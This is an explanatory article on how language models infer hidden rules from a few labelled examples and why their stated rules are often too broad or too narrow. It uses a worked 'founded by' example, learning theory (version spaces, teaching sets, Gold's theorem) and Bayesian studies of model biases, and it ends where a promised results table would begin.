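# How language models infer rules from a few labelled examples, and why the rules are often incomplete

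## Examples, rules and the ways a rule can be wrong

Inductive reasoning means drawing a general conclusion from particular cases. One common form is working out an unstated rule from cases that someone has sorted into those that fit it and those that do not. People do this when they learn what a word covers or infer an unwritten policy from past decisions. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do it too. A language model continues a given text, called the prompt, with likely words. If the prompt contains a few sorted cases, the model can continue it by labelling a new case or describing the rule behind the old ones. Picking up a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights (the numbers set by training).

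Induction, unlike proof, does not guarantee that its conclusion is true. In *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) treat it as a defining feature of the task that more than one rule may explain all the observations. A model can therefore infer a rule that fits every example in its prompt but is still wrong.

### Labelling a case and stating a rule

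After showing a model some labelled examples, a researcher can ask it to label a new case or to state the rule. Success at one task does not ensure success at the other. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces a dataset that tests both tasks with the same kind of examples. Each example is a string of five lower-case words or digits labelled True or False according to a simple hidden rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". On the three kinds of rule it handled best, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, labelled every ordinary new string correctly but stated the rule correctly in 72% of trials.

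*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) found a wider gap with the same model. The objects varied in size, colour and shape, and a hidden rule determined which of them an invented adjective such as "wudsy" described. GPT-4 saw about 75 objects in 25 small sets. At each step it had to state the rule and label the next set, with the correct labels for all earlier sets in view. Of the hidden rules, 34 could be expressed using only the logical terms "and", "or", "not" and "either but not both". For these rules, 93.4% of GPT-4's labels in the last quarter of the sequence were right, but its final stated rule matched the hidden one in only 15 of the 34 cases (44.1%).

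A label reveals little about how the model chose it. Random guessing gets half of yes-or-no labels right on average, and a model might do much better by noticing that a new case resembles earlier ones, without using any condition it could put into words. A written rule commits the model to more, because it fixes a label for every possible case, including those nobody has thought of yet.

A written rule may also sound right and fail in use. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, imagine one person pointing at ten objects and calling out "Red!" or "Blue!" to a listener who does not speak the language. Seeing whether the two agree on another ten objects is a better check of the listener's understanding than asking for a description, which may only echo the speaker's wording. The researchers test language models in the same way. One model labels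 texts under a hidden instruction, and a second model sees the labelled texts and tries to write an instruction that would produce those labels. The first model then applies the new instruction to held-out cases, which the second model has not seen, and the researchers measure how closely the resulting labels match those produced under the hidden instruction.

### The founder example

A small example shows how a rule can pass every check that the prompt allows and still be wrong. Each case is a pair (x, y), and the labels follow this rule:

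*x was founded by y, where x is an organisation and y is a person.*

This is the target rule, which produced the labels and which the model is meant to find. The model does not see the rule, only two positive examples (cases that fit), (Microsoft, Bill Gates) and (Ford Motor Company, Henry Ford), and two negative examples (cases that do not), (Microsoft, Satya Nadella) and (Ford Motor Company, Alan Mulally). Gates founded Microsoft with Paul Allen, but the rule requires only that y be a founder. Nadella and Mulally became chief executives of companies that others had founded decades earlier.

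Suppose the model answers "x was founded by y". This gets the central relation right but omits the two type constraints, which restrict what kind of thing can fill a place in a rule. Another model might answer "company founded by a person". The table compares both answers with the target rule, first on the four cases in the prompt and then on three new ones.

| Case | Target rule | "x was founded by y" | "Company founded by a person" |
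|---|---|---|---|
| (Microsoft, Bill Gates), shown | fits | fits | fits |
| (Ford Motor Company, Henry Ford), shown | fits | fits | fits |
| (Microsoft, Satya Nadella), shown | does not fit | does not fit | does not fit |
| (Ford Motor Company, Alan Mulally), shown | does not fit | does not fit | does not fit |
| (Saint Petersburg, Peter the Great), new | does not fit | **fits** | does not fit |
| (Visa, Bank of America), new | does not fit | **fits** | does not fit |
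| (Red Cross, Henry Dunant), new | fits | fits | **does not fit** |

The entries in bold are the errors. Peter the Great founded Saint Petersburg in 1703, but a city is not an organisation in the sense intended here. Visa began in 1958 as a card programme of Bank of America, so its founder is a bank, not a person. The Red Cross is an organisation with a human founder, but it is not a company.

All three rules are fitting rules, meaning that they give the right label to each of the four examples in the prompt. Chen and colleagues propose grading an induced rule by its "observation coverage", the share of the observed cases that it gets right when a program or another model applies it to each in turn. Both wrong answers would score four out of four. Coverage gives useful feedback on a rule that fails some of its examples, but it can't distinguish between rules that fit them all.

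The type constraints matter even though "founded by" is the obvious point of the four cases, because definitions in actual use contain such constraints. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary with which websites mark up their content for search engines, has a property called *founder*, which between 100,000 and a million web domains use. Its definition is "A person or organization who founded this organization". An older copy has the narrower wording "A person who founded this organization", which matches the target rule above. (Visa, Bank of America) fits the newer wording but not the older one, and Saint Petersburg fits neither. Readers cannot choose between the two versions from the ordinary meaning of "founded", because the versions differ in what the people who wrote them wanted to include.

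### Five relations between an inferred rule and the target

The set of all cases that a rule accepts is its extension. Two rules with different wording can have the same extension, and the psychologists Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, count such rules as identical. An example in the survey by Chen and colleagues shows why this is sensible. The sequence −1, 1, −1, 1, ... has the general term (−1)ⁿ, but cos(nπ) gives the same value for every whole number n from 1 upwards, so a model that answers with either formula has found the rule. Non-uniqueness causes trouble when two rules agree on the examples but differ on other cases.

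Let T be the set of cases that the target rule accepts, and H the set that the learner's inferred rule accepts. If neither set is empty, the two can be related in five ways, which Klayman and Ha draw as pairs of circles.

| Relation | Definition | An inferred rule of this kind in the founder example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | H and T have the same members | "y is a person who founded the organisation x" |
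| Too broad | H contains all of T and more | "x was founded by y" |
| Too narrow | H contains only part of T and nothing else | "company founded by a person" |
| Partly overlapping | H and T share members, and each also has members that the other lacks | "x is a company that y founded" |
| Disjoint | H and T share no members | "y has run x but did not found it" |

A rule is usually too broad because it leaves out a condition, and too narrow because it adds one. The partly overlapping rule in the table does both, since it restricts x to companies rather than organisations and drops the constraint on y. It therefore wrongly accepts (Visa, Bank of America) and wrongly rejects (Red Cross, Henry Dunant), although it too labels all four original cases correctly. The disjoint rule gets all four labels wrong and is the only rule in the table that the prompt excludes. A single positive example excludes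 every disjoint rule, because a rule that fits must accept that example and so share at least one member with T.

How a guess is wrong depends on the correct rule as well as on the guess. Klayman and Ha give the example of guessing "numbers increasing by 2" as the rule for sequences of three numbers. If the correct rule is "increasing numbers", the guess is too narrow. If it is "three even numbers", the two rules partly overlap: 1, 3, 5 fits only the guess, and 4, 6, 2 fits only the correct rule. If it is "consecutive even numbers", the guess is too broad. So nobody can tell from the wording of a guess alone which kind of error it contains.

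Whether a rule is incomplete also depends on which cases count as possible. Klayman and Ha define their sets within a "universe" to which the rule is meant to apply. In the founder example, the universe is all pairs of things, including cities and banks. If it held only pairs of an organisation and a person, the answer "x was founded by y" would match the target, because the missing constraints would have nothing to exclude. A user who takes such pairs from a company register may never notice that the rule is incomplete. The error appears when someone applies the rule to a list that also contains cities.

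A rule can be too broad, with conditions that are necessary but not sufficient, or too narrow, with conditions that are sufficient but not necessary. Which error is worse depends on how the rule is used. In Klayman and Ha's examples, a personnel director may worry most about hiring someone incompetent (a wrong acceptance), while with a serious communicable disease, missing a true case (a wrong rejection) does more harm. The two errors also need different tests, because only a case that the inferred rule accepts can reveal a wrong acceptance.

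### Three sources of error

The five relations describe how a rule is wrong, but not why the learner arrived at it. There are three possible reasons, and they need different remedies.

The examples may fit more than one rule. In the founder example every x is a company and every y is a person, so the labels don't show how the rule treats anything else. Each further label would eliminate the candidate rules that get it wrong, but many rules fit all four labels. Sherburn and colleagues had this problem when they built their dataset. Strings of lower-case words cannot show whether the rule "contains the word 'dog'" also covers "DOG", so they had to add unusual strings to the prompts to pin the rule down. Even then, more than one rule can fit. A model could be using the rule "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'" instead of "contains the word 'lizard'", and its labels would be perfect as long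 as the made-up word never appeared. Spangher and colleagues point out that a finite set of examples can support infinitely many candidate rules. When the examples fit several rules, better reasoning about them does not help, and the learner needs either more examples or some other information about the rule.

A learner may also prefer the wrong rule among those that fit. Its choice depends on its prior, which is how strongly it favours each candidate rule before it sees any examples. A learner used to database definitions, which commonly say what type of thing goes in each field, might give the full target rule after seeing the same four cases. But this habit would be no safer in general, because if the labels had come from the plain rule "x was founded by y", the learner's added type constraints would have made its answer too narrow.

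When a learner infers a wrong rule that fits all the examples, the examples did not rule it out and the learner chose it. An experimenter can measure how much each contributes by varying either the examples or the learner and holding the other fixed. Adding (Saint Petersburg, Peter the Great) and (Visa, Bank of America) as negative examples shows whether the model supplies the constraints once they are needed to fit the labels. Keeping the original four cases and trying different models, or different wordings of the request, shows how much the answer depends on the learner. A single wrong answer is weak evidence that the learner prefers one kind of rule, since a learner that picked at random among the fitting rules would often be wrong too. Choosing the same kind of rule across many tasks is better evidence.

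Finally, the learner may fail to use information that the examples do provide. If the prompt lists (Saint Petersburg, Peter the Great) as a negative example and the model still answers "x was founded by y", the answer contradicts a label in the prompt. This failure is the easiest to detect, because anyone can check the stated rule against the labelled examples. It accounts for much of what Loo and colleagues observed. They counted GPT-4's final rule as a match if it gave the right label to every object already shown, so each of the 19 rules that did not match must have contradicted at least one label in the prompt. When the hidden rule was "blue or small", for instance, the model's final answer was in effect "small triangles and small rectangles", which agreed with only 70% of the labels. Three sizes, three colours and three shapes make just 27 kinds of object, so the examples, about 75 objects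 in all, must have covered most of them and given GPT-4 the information it needed to find a correct rule.

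## What a set of examples can and cannot settle

How much a set of examples narrows the choice of rule depends on which rules are possible and which cases the examples cover. If there are only a few possible rules, we can work out exactly which ones the examples eliminate.

### Eliminating candidate rules

Suppose a learner in the founder example considers only rules with three parts. The first part is the relation between x and y, which can be "founded by", "led by" (now or in the past) or "associated with". The second restricts x to organisations, restricts it to companies, or leaves it unrestricted. The third restricts y to people or leaves it unrestricted. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 candidate rules, one of which is the target.

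The candidate rules that fit every example seen so far form the version space. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described how to track it. After each new example, the learner discards every candidate that conflicts with the example's label. Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy, used this method. The table shows this method applied to the 18 rules, starting with the four original cases.

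| Case | Label | Rules eliminated | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Microsoft, Bill Gates) | fits | none | 18 |
| (Ford Motor Company, Henry Ford) | fits | none | 18 |
| (Microsoft, Satya Nadella) | does not fit | all with "led by" or "associated with" | 6 |
| (Ford Motor Company, Alan Mulally) | does not fit | none | 6 |
| (Saint Petersburg, Peter the Great) | does not fit | those with no constraint on x | 4 |
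| (Visa, Bank of America) | does not fit | those with no constraint on y | 2 |
| (Red Cross, Henry Dunant) | fits | "company founded by a person" | 1 |

The two original positive examples eliminate none of the 18 rules. Gates and Ford both founded and led their companies, so every rule accepts both pairs. The Nadella example eliminates twelve rules. The Mulally example would have eliminated the same twelve, so adding it after Nadella eliminates no more. Adding a hundred more companies paired with later chief executives would still leave six rules.

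Those six rules label cities and banks differently but label many other cases the same. All six accept (Apple, Steve Jobs) and reject (Apple, Tim Cook), so a learner that has seen only the four original cases can label both pairs correctly without identifying which of the six is the target.

A finite set of examples can single out a rule only from a given list of candidates. The last row leaves a single rule only because the list was so short. Suppose the learner also considers a version of each rule with the added condition "and x dates from before 1980". Now there are 36 candidates, and two of them fit all seven cases, because Microsoft (1975), Ford (1903) and the Red Cross (1863) all meet the extra condition. A positive example such as (Google, Larry Page) would rule out the version with the date condition, but the learner could then consider another condition that all the positive examples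 share.

### Examples chosen by a teacher

Three of the seven cases were unnecessary. Someone who knows the target rule could show just these four:

- (Red Cross, Henry Dunant), which fits
- (Microsoft, Satya Nadella), which does not fit
- (Saint Petersburg, Peter the Great), which does not fit
- (Visa, Bank of America), which does not fit

Dunant's pair eliminates every rule that requires a company. Each negative example then shows that one condition of the target rule is necessary: y must have founded x, x must be an organisation, and y must be a person. No set of three examples would be enough. Only a positive example can eliminate "company founded by a person", because that rule rejects everything the target rule rejects. No single negative example can show that two conditions are necessary, because each breaks exactly one condition and meets the other two.

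A set like this is a teaching set. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines a teaching sequence as a series of labelled examples that only the target rule fits, out of all the rules in a given class. The sequence has to work for any learner that gives a fitting rule, so teacher and learner can't agree on a code in which, say, the choice of the first example identifies the rule. The teaching dimension of the class is the largest number of examples that any of its rules needs, which is four for the 18 founder rules.

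The pattern of one positive example and one negative example per condition is general. Goldman and Kearns prove that if a rule joins r conditions with "and", each condition is either present or absent, and the learner knows which conditions might be in the rule, then r + 1 examples are enough. The positive example satisfies the r conditions and none of the other candidates, which rules those candidates out. Each negative example is a near miss that breaks one of the r conditions. A negative example that breaks two conditions is much less useful. For example, (Jamestown, Virginia Company) is an English settlement founded by a company. After the four original cases, it would eliminate only one of the six remaining rules, the one with no constraint on either x or y, because its label doesn't show which of the two broken conditions made it negative.

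Even a rule that looks simple can be very hard to teach. Suppose a class contains the rule "x was founded by y" and, for each founded pair in the world, a rule that accepts every founded pair except that one. To teach the plain rule, the teacher must present every founded pair, because each positive example eliminates only one possible exception. The number of examples needed is therefore one less than the number of rules, and Goldman and Kearns show that no class of the same size can require more. If the learner knows that there is an exception, however, one negative example is enough to identify it.

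Rules with "or" cause a related difficulty. A teacher can force the learner to add an alternative by showing a positive example that the current rule rejects. But Goldman and Kearns point out that the teacher cannot limit how many alternatives the learner includes, so their result for such rules requires the learner to know the number in advance. The "'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'" rule that Sherburn and colleagues could not exclude is an example.

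In the worst case, a learner that picks its own examples and asks for their labels needs at least as many as a teacher would provide, and often more. Four yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 16 rules, so with 18 candidates the learner will sometimes need a fifth question. The teacher needs only four examples because it already knows the rule.

A characteristic sample is a similar idea with a weaker requirement. It must be enough for a suitable learning algorithm to identify the rule, but not necessarily for every learner that fits the data. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses the concept for rules that rewrite strings of letters. One such rule, for strings of a's and b's, turns an "a" into a "b" whenever the letter before it is a "b". Each letter's output depends only on that letter and the one before it. For rules of this kind, the characteristic sample consists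 of all strings of up to two letters, together with their outputs. There are seven such strings, counting the empty string. If the learner knows that the rule looks back only one letter, these seven examples determine the outputs for the infinitely many longer strings. A rule that looked back two letters could agree on all seven and differ on "bba".

When a learner fails on a prompt that contains a characteristic sample, then, its examples were not at fault.

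### Examples drawn at random

Usually nobody has chosen the examples to be as informative as possible. A standard result gives the number needed when they come at random. Schapire and Xi (2008), in *COS 511*, the lecture notes of a Princeton course on machine learning theory, state it for a learner that considers a finite set of rules H and outputs one that fits all m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule is wrong on no more than a share ε of future cases, if

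m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules and ln is the natural logarithm. For the 18 founder rules, 59 examples are enough to keep the error at or below 10% (ε = 0.1) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), since (2.89 + 3.00) / 0.1 = 58.9.

In the proof, a rule is bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of cases. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, and m independent examples right with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

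The bound grows only with the logarithm of |H|, so a learner can consider far more rules with a modest increase in examples. With 18 million candidate rules instead of 18, the bound rises from 59 examples to 198. Schapire and Xi call the bound very loose as a number but a good guide to how the quantities are related.

The |H| term is needed because the learner chooses its rule to fit the examples. As Schapire and Xi explain, the fit is then certain and is no evidence in itself. A rule that is wrong on 10% of cases passes 30 random examples with probability 0.9³⁰, about 4%, but that calculation applies only if the learner has settled on the rule before it is tested on those 30 cases. Success on held-out cases is therefore stronger evidence than success on the same number of cases in the prompt.

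The bound guarantees a low error rate, but a rule that meets it may still differ from the target rule. If cities with human founders make up 1% of all cases, a rule whose only mistake is accepting them is wrong 1% of the time, which is within the permitted 10%. The probability that 59 random examples contain no such city is 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%, so this rule will often fit all the examples.

The result also assumes that the examples and the future cases are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as likely to appear among the examples as among the future cases. A prompt can easily violate this assumption. It is a standard one, which Baum and Haussler make for neural networks in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*

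A user who takes every example from a company register and then applies the rule to a wider list violates this premise. The six "founded by" rules give each entry in the register the same label, so they all still fit after a million examples. The guarantee covers further entries from the register but not the wider list. If half the entries in that list are cities with their human founders, "x was founded by y" will be wrong on that half.

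### Positive examples alone

People often give only positive examples, for instance when they paste in a few items and ask for more of the same. Some positive example will contradict a rule that is too narrow, as (Red Cross, Henry Dunant) contradicts "company founded by a person", but none will contradict a rule that is too broad. Every pair that fits the target rule also fits the broader rule "x was founded by y", so no number of correct positive examples will give a learner a reason to drop it.

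A learner may do better if it starts with the narrowest of the six "founded by" rules, "company founded by a person", and widens it only when a positive example doesn't fit. Dunant's pair would lead it to widen the rule to the target, and no later positive example would lead it to widen the rule further.

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved that for some classes of rules no strategy works, including caution. He was studying languages, which he treated as sets of sentences, but the argument applies to any sets. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a plain version. A learner sees an endless sequence of positive examples that includes every member of the target set, in any order and possibly with repeats. After each example, the learner names a rule. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the right one. Gold called this identification in the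 limit. There is no deadline, and the learner doesn't have to know when it has succeeded.

Suppose, for example, that the candidate rules are "1 to 1", "1 to 2", "1 to 3" and so on without end, plus "all whole numbers from 1 up". A learner that always names the largest number seen so far as the limit will get every finite rule right but never arrive at "all whole numbers". A learner that switches to "all whole numbers" after seeing 1 to 50 will be wrong if the rule was "1 to 50", and no later example will correct it.

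No strategy in between succeeds either. Suppose a teacher shows the learner the number 1 repeatedly until it names the rule "1 to 1", then mixes in 2s until it names "1 to 2", then 3s, and so on. If the learner never names the rule at some stage, the teacher keeps showing the same numbers forever, and the learner fails on that rule. If it names the rule at every stage, the sequence will include every whole number, so the right answer is "all whole numbers", but the learner has kept changing its answer and never settled on that one. The same argument works for any class that contains an endless chain of ever larger sets together with the set of everything in the chain.

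Labelled negative examples let the learner reject rules that are too broad. It can list the candidate rules in a fixed order and always choose the first one that fits every example so far. If it chooses "all whole numbers" and the rule is "1 to 50", the number 51 will eventually appear with the label "does not fit". Gold showed that this method succeeds for very large classes of languages when the learner sees both positive and negative examples, including some classes for which positive examples are not enough.

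### Learners that prefer short descriptions

Children learn their first language mostly without being told which sentences are wrong, so many linguists and psychologists took Gold's theorem as evidence that children must be born with restrictions on the languages they consider. Others replied that a general preference could be enough. A child might favour simpler rules, or might notice that sentences it expected never occur and treat their absence as evidence that those sentences are wrong.

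Johnson argues that the theorem still applies to both suggestions, because it covers every possible learner, including learners with preferences. Johnson also argues that the theorem reveals little about children. Under the theorem, a learner must succeed on every possible sequence of examples, however contrived, and has unlimited time, while children learn from ordinary speech within a few years. The learner must also identify exactly the right language, although a close approximation would be enough in practice.

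*Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) uses a different standard of success and reaches a more favourable answer. Its learner prefers the rule that gives the shortest total description of the input, which is the length of the rule plus the length of the examples when encoded using that rule. An example to which the rule gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so likelier examples have shorter codes.

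They illustrate this with a text that repeats "Hi! Bye!" without end. The rule "each word is 'Hi!' or 'Bye!' with equal probability" can never be contradicted by this text, but it needs one bit to encode each word. The rule "'Hi! Bye!' repeats" may take longer to state, but after that the words need no more bits. If stating it takes 20 extra bits, it gives the shorter total from the twenty-first word on. The learner abandons the broad rule without seeing any negative examples, because a broad rule spreads its probability over many things that never occur. Bayesian accounts of concept learning contain a similar idea, the size principle.

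The mathematical results concern an ideal learner that considers every pattern a computer program could produce and gives more weight to shorter programs. Suppose this learner guesses each next word in an endless text, and the shortest program that describes how the text arises is K bits long. The expected number of guesses that break the rules of the language is then at most K/ln 2. If K is 1,000, the bound is about 1,443 errors however long the text continues, so the error rate must fall towards zero.

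This does not contradict Gold, because Hsu and colleagues prove a weaker result from stronger assumptions. They assume that the input comes from a process that a computer program could simulate, including any randomness in it. Their learner succeeds if it predicts accurately, whether or not it recovers the grammar behind the text. No computer can carry out the ideal learner's calculation exactly, and how closely a real learner can approximate it is an open question. The learner may also need a great deal of input. Hsu and colleagues report estimates ranging from a few months of exposure to more than a lifetime, depending on which restriction in English is being learned.

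The first assumption matters most for rules inferred from a prompt. The learner comes to predict the process that supplies the examples, which may follow a different rule from the one the user has in mind. If a user who means "organisation founded by a person" copies every positive example from a register of companies, the absence of charities and universities looks like a regularity. A learner that prefers short descriptions will eventually adopt "company founded by a person", because this rule encodes the examples more briefly. Each further entry from the register will strengthen its preference for this rule, even though it is too narrow.

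## Which of the fitting rules a model prefers

In the founder example, six of the 18 candidate rules fit all four original cases. A model that writes down one of the six has chosen it for some reason other than the labels. Psychologists and statisticians often analyse such choices with Bayes's rule, which combines how plausible a learner found each rule beforehand with how well that rule predicts the examples.

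### Prior, likelihood and the size of a rule

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior probability for each candidate rule. After seeing the examples, it multiplies each prior by a likelihood, which is the probability of getting those examples if that rule were the target:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the posterior probabilities, which add up to 1.

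The likelihood depends on how the examples were chosen. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) describes a likelihood, proposed by Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths in 2001, that assumes each positive example is drawn at random from the cases the target rule accepts. If a rule accepts |h| cases, each has a 1/|h| chance of being drawn, so n independent draws have a likelihood of 1/|h|ⁿ. A rule that rejects any of the positive examples has a likelihood of zero. Among the fitting rules, those that accept fewer cases therefore have higher likelihoods, which is called the size principle.

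Suppose the broad rule, "x was founded by y", accepts 1,000 pairs, and the typed rule, which is the target and adds two type constraints, accepts 600 of them. Suppose the learner's prior favours the broad rule by 5 to 1, perhaps because it is shorter. Each positive example is 1,000/600, or about 1.67, times as likely under the typed rule as under the broad rule.

| Positive examples | Evidence for the typed rule | Odds after combining with the prior | Probability of the typed rule |
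|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 to 1 for the broad rule | 17% |
| 1 | 1.67 | 3 to 1 for the broad rule | 25% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.8 to 1 for the broad rule | 36% |
| 3 | 4.6 | 1.1 to 1 for the broad rule | 48% |
| 4 | 7.7 | 1.5 to 1 for the typed rule | 61% |
| 8 | 60 | 12 to 1 for the typed rule | 92% |

Two positive examples favour the typed rule by a factor of 2.8, which is too little to overturn the prior, but four favour it by a factor of 7.7, which is enough. All four examples also fit the broad rule, but four random draws from its 1,000 pairs would probably have included a city or a corporate founder. The chance that all four would meet the type constraints is 0.6⁴, or 13%.

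A learner seeking the shortest total description of the rule and the examples faces the same trade-off. A prior of 5 to 1 corresponds to 2.3 extra bits for stating the type constraints, and each positive example then takes 0.74 fewer bits to encode. From the fourth example on, the total description is shorter with the constraints than without them.

This changes if whoever supplied the examples ignored the rule when choosing them. If someone picks pairs at random from an encyclopedia and then looks up their labels, the chance of picking (Microsoft, Bill Gates) is the same whichever rule is the target, and its label is "fits" under both. The likelihoods are equal, so the odds stay at 5 to 1 however many such examples there are. The odds change only when a pair such as (Saint Petersburg, Peter the Great) turns up, because its label depends on which rule is the target.

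The right conclusion therefore depends on how someone chose the examples, which a prompt seldom states. A user who pastes in a few items and asks for more like them has probably picked items that fit the rule, while a user who pastes in a log of past decisions probably hasn't selected them that way. It would also be wrong to treat the examples from the company register as random draws from all the pairs that fit the rule. If 400 of the 600 typed pairs involve companies, that assumption would make four positive examples from the register favour "company founded by a person" over the target rule by (600/400)⁴, or about 5 to 1.

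A Bayesian learner can label a new case without settling on one rule, by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the rules that accept the case. If the broad and typed rules were the only candidates, the learner would give (Saint Petersburg, Peter the Great) a 64% chance of fitting after two positive examples and a 39% chance after four. With a single written rule, the pair is either accepted or rejected, and a reader can't tell how close the decision was.

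People's judgements show some sign of the size principle. Peterson and Griffiths tested it using people's ratings of how similar pairs of things are, such as a zebra and a lion. If the principle holds, sharing a rare property should raise similarity more than sharing a common one. They estimated how much weight each property carried in the ratings and correlated it with the number of things that had the property. The correlation averaged −0.43 across 15 categories of words and −0.63 across 17 smaller sets, and five sets of photographs gave similar results. The strength of the effect varied a good deal, and they could not identify why. Navarro and Perfors had already shown that the same pattern can arise in a learner that assumes nothing about random draws and looks for properties whose holders resemble one another. The correlations are therefore better evidence that people take into account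 how many things share a property than that they reason about how someone chose the examples.

### Whether language models weigh evidence this way

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models learn to apply something like Bayes's rule during training, without being programmed to. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model that predicts its next word well has to infer from the earlier text what kind of document it is. The model infers what the examples in a prompt have in common in the same way. To test the idea, Xie and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network, including the transformer design behind current language models, on a small artificial dataset of coherent documents. Both learned new tasks from examples in the prompt. On this account the prior comes from the training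 text, and a model should favour the kinds of rules that were common there.

Later theory gave the prior a larger role. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, point out that some earlier results implied that examples always make a prompt less ambiguous, although in practice examples sometimes do not help. They attribute the discrepancy to the assumption that all tasks are about equally likely beforehand. In their analysis, when the priors are unequal, examples have to pass a threshold before they help, much as the typed rule above needed four positive examples to overtake the broad one.

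These are mathematical accounts of idealised models. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested real models for a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the examples carries no information. Suppose a learner gives the next case a 70% chance of fitting, draws a label at random from that forecast, adds the label to the examples and forecasts again. Averaged over the labels it might have drawn, the new forecast must still be 70%, because the learner can't gain information from evidence it made up. This is the martingale property. In three experiments, Falck and colleagues found that the models violated it and that their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning predicts, and they conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

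A learner could fail this exact test and still lean towards smaller rules as positive examples accumulate. That tendency is the part of the Bayesian account that matters most for missing type constraints, and Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested for it directly in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*. They used the number game, a psychology task in which a computer program produces some whole numbers up to 100 and the player judges which others it would produce. If it has produced 2, 16 and 4, the rule might be "even numbers", which accepts 50 numbers, or "powers of 2", which accepts seven. By the size principle, the three examples favour powers of 2 by (50/7)³, or about 364 to 1. The researchers also made a version with 500 well-known cities, where Frankfurt and Marseille might be examples of European cities or of cities in the northern hemisphere.

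Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, judged every number or city in turn, and the researchers checked which of the fitting rules best matched each model's answers. When asked a plain question, the models shifted little or not at all towards the smallest rule as the number of examples rose from one to four. They mostly accepted too many numbers or cities. In the number game, Llama-3-8B said yes to 85% of the questions, compared with 24% for people.

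When the prompt began by listing the properties of each number, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of 2, most of the models did move towards the smallest rule as examples accumulated. GPT-4o matched people closely on the number game, but results for the other models were uneven, and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear pattern. GPT-4o scored 0.98 out of 1 when asked directly whether numbers had these properties, so it had the knowledge but apparently did not use it until the prompt listed the properties. That list was also close to a list of candidate rules, so this version tests how a model chooses among candidates more than whether it can come up with them.

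In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), a language model proposes candidate rules in words, and a separate calculation reweights them by prior and likelihood. This method matched human judgements more closely than the alternatives tested and had higher average accuracy on concept-learning tasks. The calculation applies the size principle, so the language model does not have to follow it.

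In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) got a different result when they gave the number game to o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model (one trained to write out long reasoning before it answers). After a single example such as 43, people accepted some nearby numbers and some that shared a property with it, while o1-mini accepted almost nothing except 43 itself. With more examples, its answers came closer to those of the Bayesian model.

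Bazigaran and Sohn then removed parts of the Bayesian model to see which version fitted best. Their divergence measure runs from 0 (identical answers) to 1.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, standard settings | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Ignores the size of rules | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses the single most probable rule | 0.60 | 0.50 |
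| Has no prior and uses the rule with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version that best fit o1-mini's answers relies only on the size of each rule. Since the candidate rules include ranges as short as one number, the smallest rule that fits the example 43 is "43", which explains why o1-mini did not generalise to other numbers. That version both drops the full model's prior and stops averaging over rules, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed. For people, by contrast, ignoring size did not worsen the fit to their answers, which is hard to reconcile with the finding by Padmanabhan and colleagues that people increasingly favour the smallest rule. The two studies measured agreement differently, one with a majority vote and the other with the full spread of answers.

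The chat models tended to accept too much when asked a plain question, while a reasoning model given one example accepted too little. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do neither.

### Measuring a model's preferences

Researchers can infer a model's prior from how it labels new texts when more than one rule fits the examples. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) did this with two versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one of their prompts, the texts labelled 1 were all positive film reviews and the texts labelled 0 were all negative restaurant reviews, so the labels could depend on either sentiment or subject. To see which rule the model was using, they tested it on positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews, for which the two rules give opposite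 labels.

Each prompt contained 16 examples, eight with each label, and each test used 1,200 cases on which the two rules disagreed. Si and colleagues repeated this for four tasks, pairing the usual rule for each dataset with alternatives such as text length or the final punctuation mark. Both versions of GPT-3 strongly preferred sentiment to nearly every alternative, but neither had a clear preference when the task was to spot toxic comments.

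The two versions behaved differently on tasks about pairs of texts. One task asked whether a first sentence implies a second, and in the examples the source of the text, government documents or fiction, always predicted the answer. The original version, davinci, labelled 88% of the test cases by source. The other version, text-davinci-002, which had further training to follow instructions, labelled only 29% by source and the rest by implication. The prompts supported both rules equally, so the difference came from the models. Si and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have included similar tasks.

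They also tried to push the models towards the less usual rule. The table gives the average share of test cases that each model labelled by that rule.

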